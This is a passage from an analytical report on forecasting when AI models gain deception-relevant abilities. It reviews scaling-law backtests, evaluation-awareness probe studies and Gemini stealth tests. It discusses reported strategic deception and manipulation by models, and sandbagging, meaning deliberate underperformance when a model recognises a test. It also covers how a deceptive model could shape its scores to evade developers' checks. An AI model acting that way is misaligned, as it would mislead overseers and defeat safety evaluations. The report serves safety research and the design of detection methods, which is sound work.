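- **Trendless:** scores have no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, not a success rate for forecasts. Another method might still forecast some of the rest, and PassUntil, fine-tuning and hints are meant for breakthrough tasks. But the figure shows that a forecaster can't assume a new task will follow a simple trend.

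The same task can also follow different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects, using the same validation text to measure loss in both. Three showed marked differences:

| Task | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean, predictable trend |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | Visible trend | No trend |
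| MMLU | Rising | Rising, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

The projects differed in details such as model architecture, prompt format and the number of answer choices on CommonsenseQA. Performance on BoolQ seemed to show no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster with only a few models of similar loss could therefore mistake a slowly developing ability for one that isn't developing.

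The choice of text for measuring loss also affects how models compare, even when every model is measured on the same held-out text. The researchers compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, changing the text reversed which group looked better.

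Lourie and colleagues note that their data came from only two projects, which may share unknown biases, and that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

### More accurate forecasts above the floor

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues challenged the view that task scores are too irregular to forecast. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted their forecasts to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (math word problems).

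They compared their law with a more flexible one whose slope can change once. The flexible law had an average error of 2.5 points, but each law was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. A two-step method, which forecasts the loss on the right answer and then converts it into accuracy, did worse. In a separate comparison, its two versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the law that forecasts accuracy directly. On ARC Challenge, one two-step version fitted the smaller models better than the flexible law did but forecast the larger ones less accurately, so a close fit to existing models is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

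These results don't contradict the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one data mixture for their main forecasts. They also fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the flat part of a breakthrough curve. This rule would leave no runs to fit for a deception test that every existing model fails. The researchers state that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

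Another series of models, trained on C4 alone without the added code and mathematics, still improved predictably at general question answering, but their scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast of how much compute a model needs before an ability appears can thus fail completely if the developer changes the training text.

A small error in a predicted score can mean a larger error in the predicted onset. Suppose −log(accuracy) falls as compute to the power −0.15, and a model is forecast to score 50%. If it actually scores 48%, it needs about 1.5 times as much compute to reach 50%. If it scores 5.6 points below the forecast, which is the size of the error on GSM8K, it needs 2.9 times as much.

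### Learned forecasts and better-tuned small models

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts, since no single formula describes every pattern. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. Its inputs are a model's scores at earlier checkpoints, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. In the tests, it received the first fifth of a run and forecast scores for the rest, so it extrapolated by a factor of at most five.

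The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The network was also more accurate than the curves on 13 tasks left out of its training. About 90% of the improvement came from learning how scores develop over a run, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

The network forecasts a range as well as a single score. Its 10–90% range contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the intended 80%. This is an advantage over methods that give only a single number, and over the emergence laws, whose intervals were too narrow.

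But a forecast can have a low average error and still miss the onset of an ability. Suppose a model scores 25% at the first nine of ten future checkpoints and 60% at the last. A forecast of 25% throughout misses the jump, yet its average error is 3.5 points. On MMLU, where small models tend to stay near chance, always predicting the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. All the tasks had fixed answer options, so the results don't cover tasks such as open conversation.

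Tuning the small models better can also improve forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning can hide a scaling law. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results to forecast the loss of a model with 268 million. They couldn't find a usable law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

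Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations of tuning settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore tends to hurt small models more, which can make improvement with scale look faster than it is and cause forecasts to place the onset too early.

Even well-tuned small models supported only limited extrapolation. The scaling laws fitted to them worked for a model about eight times as large as the largest in the fit. For still larger models, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave diverging predictions, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. These forecasts were of loss, so they don't include the error from converting loss into a task score.

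### Comparing the methods

The table brings together the main tests of each method. Extrapolation factors are ratios of training compute, unless the entry gives another measure.

| Method and source | Extrapolation factor | Were the fitted models at the floor? | Error | Did the forecast precede the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law for HumanEval pass rates, OpenAI | At least 1,000 | No | No figure given; less accurate on the easiest problems | Yes, registered during training |
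| PassUntil, Hu and colleagues | 2.6 | Near it, but with measurable pass rates | 0.05% to 21% of the true pass rate | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 | Yes | Less than 0.1 nats | No |
| Hints, van Adrichem and colleagues (Delphi on GSM8K) | 1,000 | Yes, without hints | Less than 3 percentage points | No |
| Benchmark scores across models, Ruan and colleagues | Not comparable, as it uses the new model's other scores | Some were | Forecasts held up on four emergent tasks | The formulas did |
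| Release date, Pimpale and colleagues | Made in 2025 for January 2026 | No | 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified; 0.73 instead of 1.13 on RE-Bench | Yes |
| Direct law for accuracy, Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 | No | 2 points on average | No |
| Neural network, Hu, Pan and colleagues | Up to 5, within one run | On some tasks | 2 points on average | No |
| Precursor circuit, Howe | About 1.2, in training steps | Yes | 19 of 20 onsets inside the interval, before a change of learning rate | Yes, with a rule fixed in advance |

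Some of the forecast errors are in a score and others are in the loss or training step at which an ability appears, so they are not on a common scale.

PassUntil's forecast extrapolated less far than its model sizes might suggest. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute rises with the square of model size, and going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters multiplies it by only about 2.6. It is unclear when the forecast was made, because the abstract describes predicting the larger model's score "before training starts", which could refer to what the method allows or to when the researchers actually made the forecast.

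The label "at the floor" is also slightly inexact for the fine-tuning tests. According to a curve fitted later with the larger models, three of the GSM8K checkpoints in the fit were already past the onset. But all three scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, so a forecaster at the time would reasonably have treated them as failing.

Among forecasts based on models with no measurable ability at the task, the hint-based forecast is the most impressive because it extrapolated to 1,000 times the compute. But it was a backtest on a single series of models. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated about as far and was made before the result was known, but it used only problems that small models could sometimes solve. Howe also made forecasts in advance, using models with no measurable ability, but only for one simple skill in small models, and the warning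 came late in the period before the skill appeared. None of these tests combined all the features that an early warning of deception would need.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their fourfold extrapolation falls far short of the thousandfold one in OpenAI's report, which concerned an ability that smaller models already had. They add that high-stakes decisions may require forecasts that long.

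### Missing evidence about false alarms

Most backtests use tasks that larger models are already known to perform. Snell and colleagues chose their four main tasks this way because they needed a true onset to compare with the forecast. Ruan and colleagues took their emergent tasks from a published list. Choosing such tasks is a sensible way to measure how accurately a method predicts an onset that occurs, but it can't show how often the method predicts an onset that never occurs.

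The difference is large for a developer. Suppose models will acquire 20 of 100 candidate skills within the next tenfold increase in compute, and a method correctly predicts 18 of those 20. The table shows how reliable its alarms would be at two false-alarm rates.

| Share of the other 80 skills that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 82% |
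| 30% | 24 | 43% |

A backtest using only the 20 skills that appeared would give the same result in both cases.

Choosing tasks this way also makes the timing easier to guess. In the fine-tuning study, the smallest model failed all four tasks and the larger two passed them by the end of training, so the onset had to lie within a fairly narrow range. A forecaster who always predicted onset slightly beyond the best model in the fit might have done quite well, so researchers should compare their methods with that simple rule. Four successes are also limited evidence, since a method that works half the time would succeed on all four about 6% of the time.

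The standard scaling law raised a false alarm on AIME when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to two weak models. Hints removed most of the error.

Howe's test on models that could not learn induction was more direct. Howe also recorded the forecasts and the conditions for rejecting them in a public code repository before the tests, and reported that two predictions had to be rejected. No independent registry held the forecasts, but recording them beforehand makes the evidence much stronger than if Howe had chosen the analysis after seeing the results.

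Researchers could test the other methods in a similar way without training new models. The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues classified would be a good starting point, because they include some on which scores stay flat or get worse. An evaluator would fit each method to the weakest models, forecast every task, and then check the forecasts against the strongest models' scores. Each forecast should include an amount of compute, such as "75% correct by 10^24 FLOP". Otherwise, someone could always defend a failed forecast by saying the ability will appear later.

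Forecasts registered before training would be better still, as long as developers also publish the ones that turn out wrong. In 2023, OpenAI planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal.

### What the successful forecasts have in common

The most consistent feature of these forecasts is that the training recipe stayed the same. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and the smaller models in similar ways, and the tests of PassUntil, fine-tuning and hints each used one model series. When Hu, Pan and colleagues tested standard formulas on model families with different training data, sizes and architectures, the errors were about four times as high as on new runs of familiar models. Methods that compare many families can work across different recipes, but they need the new model's scores on other tests.

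Successful forecasts also began with a measure on which the models used for the fit showed some progress. Repeated sampling, fine-tuning and hints each provided such a measure, while Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored too close to chance. No forecaster successfully used flat scores on ordinary tests alone to predict where those scores would start to rise.

Many of the better forecasts also reduced noise by averaging over enough questions or training runs. OpenAI noted that performance on a single HumanEval problem can get worse with scale, even though the average over a group of problems was predictable. On the Delphi ladder, averaging several runs at each compute budget cut the error by about two thirds. A single test of one deception-relevant ability, run on one model of each size, lacks both kinds of averaging. The evaluator would need many varied questions and, at the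 smaller sizes, several training runs.

Most of the successful forecasts predicted either a score at a known scale or a nearby onset. The fine-tuning study's forecast of a more distant onset for APPS remains untested. The strongest results therefore support forecasts for the next model in a familiar series much better than forecasts of when a skill that no model yet shows will first appear.

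## Forecasts made for deception-relevant abilities

Researchers have made few forecasts of deception-relevant abilities. The most explicit is a scaling law for evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use. A later study that tested more sizes per model family contradicts it. Some developers also repeat deception-related tests on successive models, and a forecaster could extrapolate those scores. But a model that recognises a test of deception might score low on purpose, a problem that tests of arithmetic mostly avoid.

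### A scaling law for evaluation awareness

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They didn't ask the models to identify tests. Instead they used linear probes to look for the distinction in each model's activations, the numbers that represent a token at each layer of the network. The method had four steps:

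1. Give the model 203 short items that contrast a test with real use. One asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation.
2. At each layer, average the activations for each side of the contrast and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that should point from real use towards tests.
3. Take 400 other prompts, some typical of tests and some of real use, and measure how far each prompt's activations lie along that direction. This is the prompt's probe score.
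4. Calculate how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompt, and keep the result from the best layer.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real-use prompt. If two test prompts score 3 and 5, and two real-use prompts score 1 and 4, the test prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless probe gets about 0.5. A probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0, but it separates the prompts as well as a probe that gets 1, so Chaudhary and colleagues used the distance from 0.5 in either direction.

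The paper reports that this distance grows as a power law in the number of parameters, and that the law could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. The paper shows a trend line but gives no exponent and doesn't test the law on a model left out of the fit. It counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend within a family.

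The researchers left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmark questions. Qwen's scores, reported in the appendix, do not rise with model size, so leaving out the one family that didn't fit makes the law look more general than it is. The results also depended on formatting, as GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template (the standard layout for a conversation) than with two alternatives.

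A power law is also an awkward formula for this measure, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 10 billion, the law would reach 0.5 at about 210 billion parameters and predict impossible values for larger models.

### A re-test with more sizes per family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied similar probes to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use. Half came from each, so guessing would score 50%. In the table, a depth near 0 means the best layer was near the model's input, and a depth near 1 means it was near the output.

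| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
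| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell with each increase in size. With 200 prompts of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.025. The drop in Qwen is about three standard errors of the difference between two scores, and the drop from the smallest to the largest Gemma model is more than four. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain such large drops, although each size is represented by a single trained model.

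In a backtest on Manek's figures, a power law fitted to the three smallest Qwen models forecasts an AUROC of 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The measured values were 0.69 and 0.73.

Manek then checked whether Qwen's results could come from memorised test questions. None of the 11 models could complete a question in words close to the original when given the first 60% of it, and Qwen did no better than the others. The test prompts were also harder for all the models to predict than similar prompts from the same dataset. These results are evidence against simple memorisation, but the models could still have learned about AI testing in general from their training text.

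The two studies examined different generations of Gemma and Llama, so Manek's results don't show that the original measurements were wrong. The only family that both examined was Qwen 2.5, and neither found a steady rise in it. Together, the studies rule out a law that applies to every family. Evaluation awareness could still rise predictably within some families, but a forecaster would have to check each one separately.

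### Probe scores and behaviour

A probe shows what information an observer can extract from a model, whether or not the model uses it. Across Manek's 11 models, the correlation between the probe's AUROC and accuracy on the direct question is about −0.09, so the probe score barely predicts how well a model will answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC 0.10 lower than the 3-billion-parameter one, but its accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC but answered at chance level, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable format.

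There is also reason to doubt that the probes detected awareness of tests at all. As Manek describes the calculation, an AUROC above 0.5 means that real-use prompts scored higher along a direction meant to point towards tests. Manek warns against reading meaning into the sign and treats the AUROC only as a measure of separation. But a probe that had found a model's concept of a test should score test prompts higher than real-use prompts.

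The result for Qwen 2.5 14B is even harder to interpret as awareness. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the input to the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words. Manek calculated each direction from the activations at the answer letter, such as A or B, so at this depth the direction can reflect only a difference between the letters. It still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, presumably because test prompts and real-use prompts contain different words.

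Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and earlier in processing, but cautions that probes can't establish this. A difference in vocabulary is a simpler explanation for the earliest peaks. Researchers could test it by running the same analysis with random directions. If the best random direction also reaches an AUROC of about 0.75, neither the original scaling law nor its failure is strong evidence about evaluation awareness.

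A forecast should therefore predict behaviour. Direct questions are a better start, but Manek used only one wording, and a model that can classify prompts when asked may not notice a test on its own. Some evidence suggests a rising trend in behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models recognised evaluations 16% more often than other models, and larger models were substantially more likely to change their behaviour in response.

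### Stealth and situational awareness in Gemini models

Google DeepMind has run the same set of tests on several generations of its Gemini models. Eleven tests measure situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about the setting it runs in. Four measure stealth, its ability to pursue a goal without alerting its overseers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one capability level for the two abilities together. A model reaches that level when the company can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

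According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did notably better on two awareness tests and much worse on one stealth test. Anyone extending this trend would have predicted little change in the next model.

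Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the next model had a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its performance on the other awareness tests was uneven, and its stealth was about the same as before, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold.

Part of the improvement may come from Google running Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives a model more time to reason. But Google had also tested Gemini 2.5 in that mode, apparently without similar success, so the extra reasoning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

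Scores on other benchmarks rose by very different amounts. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose only from 76.2% to 80.6%. A forecaster using benchmark scores to predict situational awareness would have needed to know which of these skills the awareness tests depend on. Eleven tests and a few models are too little data to determine that.

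The number of tests solved is also a coarse measure, because a model with a 2% pass rate on a test and one with a 20% pass rate could both count as failing it. Pass rates on each test would be more useful to a forecaster. Google ran most of its models 50 times on each test, which is enough to distinguish those two rates, though a model that fails all 50 attempts could still have a true pass rate as high as about 6%. Google also doesn't publish the training compute of these models, so outsiders can only plot their scores by release date.

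Google's outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That judgement depends on these abilities staying weak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show that at least one of them can improve quickly.

### Persuasion, games and unseen reasoning

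A deceiver must also get the target to believe something. In a study with 610 participants, Google compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who read flashcards arguing for or against a position. The Gemini models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade, so the newer model was more inclined to manipulate but not measurably better at persuading. Gemini 3.1 Pro then matched Gemini 3 Pro's best result on changing beliefs, an odds ratio of 3.6 relative to the flashcards.

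This series is flat so far, but it measures persuasion in general, which can succeed through honest arguments. Games in which players must lie test deception more directly. Shi and colleagues' survey of 50 deception benchmarks includes WOLF, which uses a social deduction game where some players hide their role and the others try to identify them. A model has less reason to refuse to lie when the rules require it, and the players talk freely instead of choosing between fixed options.

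Ratings from such games need care, because they are relative. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A deceiver rated 200 Elo points above the players trying to catch it should win 76% of the time. If the next generation of models is 300 points better at both lying and detecting lies, the win rate stays at 76%, even though those models would fool a person of unchanged skill much more easily. To track deceptive ability over time, an evaluator has to keep the same opponents. But the win rate becomes uninformative once models improve enough, since a deceiver 600 points ahead already wins 97% of games.

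Many developers monitor the reasoning a model writes while it works through a problem, so a model that can plan a deception without writing it down is harder to catch. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, with no decline from the previous generation. This is reassuring about monitoring, but it doesn't measure how much the model could work out without writing anything down. To forecast that ability, an evaluator could require models of increasing size to answer immediately, and record how many steps of reasoning a problem can involve before each model's accuracy falls below 50%.

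Forecasters have hardly any scores to extrapolate for other kinds of deception. Every benchmark in Shi and colleagues' survey tests invented falsehoods, but only 18% test the omission of relevant facts. Only three include statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses on them. A forecast based on these benchmarks could miss progress in the kinds of deception that are hardest to catch by checking facts.

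### When a low score may be deliberate

Smith and Chughtai (2025) warn that a model with enough situational awareness could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in an evaluation. Asking a model what someone believes, rather than asking it to lie, reduces refusals but doesn't help with sandbagging, because the model could also answer belief questions incorrectly to appear harmless.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes tests of whether models covertly pursue goals that conflict with those of their developers or users. Apollo acknowledges that ability and inclination are hard to separate in its tests, and expects the most capable models to increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but states that Anthropic was not highly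 confident in its methods for eliciting them. The report also considers whether deception could have distorted the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Jermyn (2022), in *Smoke without fire is scary*, considers a case in which a developer measures deception-relevant abilities across models of increasing size, and the scores rise before falling in the largest models. Either the largest models are less capable of deception, or they are capable enough to hide it. The first explanation suggests that continued scaling is safe, and the second that it is dangerous.

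Jermyn favours the second explanation because abilities usually improve with scale and exceptions are rare. This argument is weaker now than in 2022 because there is more evidence that scores can fall for ordinary reasons, which makes a fall less suspicious. Lourie and colleagues found many irregular trends on ordinary tasks, and Hagendorff's second-order deception scores fell because models made a consistent mistake.

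For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its largest model is hiding an ability. Suppose also that the model's score would fall 50% of the time if it were hiding an ability and 10% of the time if it weren't. After seeing the score fall, the developer should raise its estimate from 5% to 21%. If the score of a model that isn't hiding an ability would fall 30% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 8%.

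Jermyn also concedes that some alignment problems may ease with scale, since larger models understand more of what people say and value. Some later evidence supports this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studied a training method in which a lie detector screens a model's responses. At the detector's most sensitive setting, 34% of responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% from a 405-billion-parameter one. The trend was noisier with less sensitive detectors. This is encouraging, but it concerns models' inclination to deceive after a particular kind of training, not their ability.

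A commenter on Jermyn's essay objected that if seeing deception is evidence of deception, then failing to see it can't also be evidence of deception. This is correct, but failing to see deception can still be evidence of skilled deception. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, clumsy at deception or skilled at it, and a test catches only the clumsy kind. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model is deceptive falls from 67% to 50%. But the probability that it is a skilled deceiver, which is the more dangerous case, rises from 33% to 50%.

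### Telling a missing ability from a hidden one

Jermyn proposes several experiments to tell the two explanations apart. The first three rows of the table come from Jermyn's essay, and the last row uses the distinction between fine-tuning that reveals an ability the model already has and fine-tuning that teaches it a new one.

| Experiment | Likely result if the ability is missing | Likely result if the model is hiding it | Main weakness |
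|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the model's internal activity | Few signs of the skill | Clear signs of the skill | The signs may reflect information the model can't use |
| Impair the model, for example with random noise | The score stays low | The score may rise | The damage must disrupt the hiding more than the skill |
| Use prompts very unlike the usual tests | The score stays low | The score may rise | The strongest models may still recognise a test |
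| Fine-tune on a few examples | The score rises slowly | The score jumps | An ability that the model has but isn't hiding would look the same |

If impairing a model raises its score, that would be strong evidence that the model was hiding the ability, because damage should not improve a skill. A score that stays low is less informative. Jermyn expects these experiments to work best on models that are only just able to hide an ability, while the largest models might continue to hide it. In that case, scores would peak at a larger model size when the evaluator impairs the models or changes the prompts.

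Jermyn finds it hard to see why planning or situational awareness would get worse with scale, so a decline in either would be especially worrying. The decline of evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 is therefore worth examining. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 77% on direct questions, while the 27-billion-parameter model scored at chance level. If the larger model were hiding what it knew, we would expect probes of its internal activity to separate the two kinds of prompt well, but their AUROC was only 0.586, the lowest for any model. This suggests that the larger model was not hiding its knowledge, but the evidence is weak because there are doubts about what the probes detect.

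The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models show the opposite pattern, with high probe AUROCs but accuracy at chance. They are among the smallest models in the study, so it is far more likely that they couldn't use the information than that they were hiding an ability. Because a model hiding an ability would show the same pattern, a gap between probe scores and behaviour is not enough to show that a model is sandbagging.

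Small models can also help detect sandbagging in larger ones. If the small models are too weak to sandbag, a forecaster can trust their scores, extrapolate from them and compare the forecast with the large model's score. Suppose the forecast is 70%, the method is usually accurate to within 5 percentage points, and the large model scores 45%. The developer would then have good reason to run the experiments in the table. This check requires an accurate forecasting method. The power law fitted to the three smallest Qwen models would have made the larger ones look suspicious, but the law was more likely to be the problem.

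Low scores at every model size are more reassuring than scores that rise and then fall. If skill at deception grows gradually, some model in the series should be skilled enough to show progress but not enough to hide it. A comment on *Smoke without fire is scary* points out that this reasoning fails if the ability appears abruptly, because the series might then skip that stage. Closely spaced model sizes and checkpoints would make skipping it less likely.

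Finally, a model that can anticipate these checks could choose its scores to pass them. Jermyn notes that if developers become suspicious of falling scores, a deceptive model could let its scores level off instead. This would be harder to detect, because an honest model's scores also level off when it reaches the limit of its ability. Jermyn therefore suggests deciding in advance how much deception-relevant ability a model can have before its developer stops relying on behavioural tests.

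## Setting a safety margin and the next test

A developer that sets such a limit also has to decide how far it can train before testing again. A forecast can help if it comes with an interval and the developer knows how far ahead the method has worked in backtests.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecast predicts that a deception-relevant ability will appear at 8 times the training compute of the developer's current model, with a 90% interval of 3 to 25 times. The next model will use 5 times the current compute. Backtests have validated the method up to an extrapolation factor of 4.

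The next model could already have the ability, even though it uses 5 times the current compute and the central estimate for the onset is 8 times. The interval leaves a 5% chance that the onset is below 3 times. If uncertainty about the onset follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is below 5 times is about 22%.

The true chance may be higher, because intervals like this can be too narrow. Snell and colleagues' intervals were too narrow on two of four tasks. If the interval of 3 to 25 contains the onset only half the time, the next model has about a 37% chance of passing the onset.

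Both the next model and the estimated onset are also beyond the validated factor of 4. The interval comes from the same fitted formula as the estimate, so it doesn't account for the formula failing at larger scales. The developer should therefore treat the 22% as a rough minimum until it has measurements nearer the end of the run.

### Weighing a late warning against a false alarm

Whether a 22% chance is acceptable depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a precaution costs F, and going without it costs L if the ability appears. If the precaution fully prevents that loss, it is worth taking when the chance p that the ability appears satisfies

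p × L > F, or p > F/L

The same forecast can support different decisions, depending on the ratio of L to F. If L is 20 times F, the developer should take the precaution when the chance reaches 5%, which happens at 3 times the current compute. If L is 4 times F, the chance has to reach 25%, which happens at about 5.35 times the current compute, so the run can finish without the precaution.

For deception, a late warning is usually worse than a false alarm. By the time it arrives, the developer may have relied on safety tests that the model could mislead and given the model access to the developer's internal systems. A false alarm wastes time and computing, and makes people less likely to act on the next alarm.

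Developers have recently accepted large delays for safety reasons. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

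Some precautions are less burdensome than a pause. The burden of extra monitoring might be a two-hundredth of the loss it prevents, in which case monitoring is worth adding even when the chance of that loss is only 0.5%. A developer can start the lighter precautions well before the lower end of the interval and keep the heavier ones for later.

### When to test during training

In the example, a checkpoint at 1.25 times the current compute, a quarter of the way through the run, would bring the finished model within the validated range, because the finished model's compute of 5 is 4 times 1.25. A checkpoint at 2 times the current compute would bring the estimated onset of 8 within range.

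The developer also needs a result before the run reaches 3 times the current compute. Suppose the run takes 100 days at a constant speed and the tests take 10 days. The run reaches that point on day 60, so the evaluator has to start testing on day 50, with a checkpoint at 2.5 times the current compute.

To decide what result would justify revising the forecast, the evaluator can calculate the score expected for each possible onset. Suppose onset means a 50% pass rate, the current model passes 6.2% of attempts, and the log-odds of passing rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

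| Onset, relative to current compute | Expected pass rate at 1.25 times | Expected pass rate at 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10.4% | 39% |
| 5 times | 8.8% | 24% |
| 8 times | 8.2% | 18% |
| 25 times | 7.4% | 13% |

The first checkpoint can reveal a large surprise, but only the second can distinguish an onset at 5 times from one at 8. If the pass rate there is 24% or more, the estimated onset falls within the run, and the developer should stop before 3 times until its safeguards are ready. With 200 independent attempts, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, too large to separate 24% from 18% reliably. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 1.3 points.

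A pass rate near 18% would support the original forecast and predict about 35% for the finished model, an extrapolation of only a factor of two. A pass rate well below 13% would suggest a later onset, but the evaluator should first rule out a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

A checkpoint of a large model usually has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute, so the evaluator should use pretraining loss to place the checkpoint on the curve. The schedule also depends on the ability developing gradually. If the ability jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, as string copying did in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, a test on day 50 may give no warning.

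### Converting compute into calendar time

A developer knows when its next run will start, but outsiders have to estimate dates from a growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time until it has grown by a factor of m is

t = log m / log g years

Effective compute counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were additional compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress then doubled in speed, two years' growth would take one year, and effective compute would grow 81-fold in that year. The table converts the invented forecast into months at these rates.

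| Annual growth | Lower end (3 times) | Central estimate (8 times) | Upper end (25 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (compute alone) | 12 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 81-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

There is evidence that progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check this estimate.

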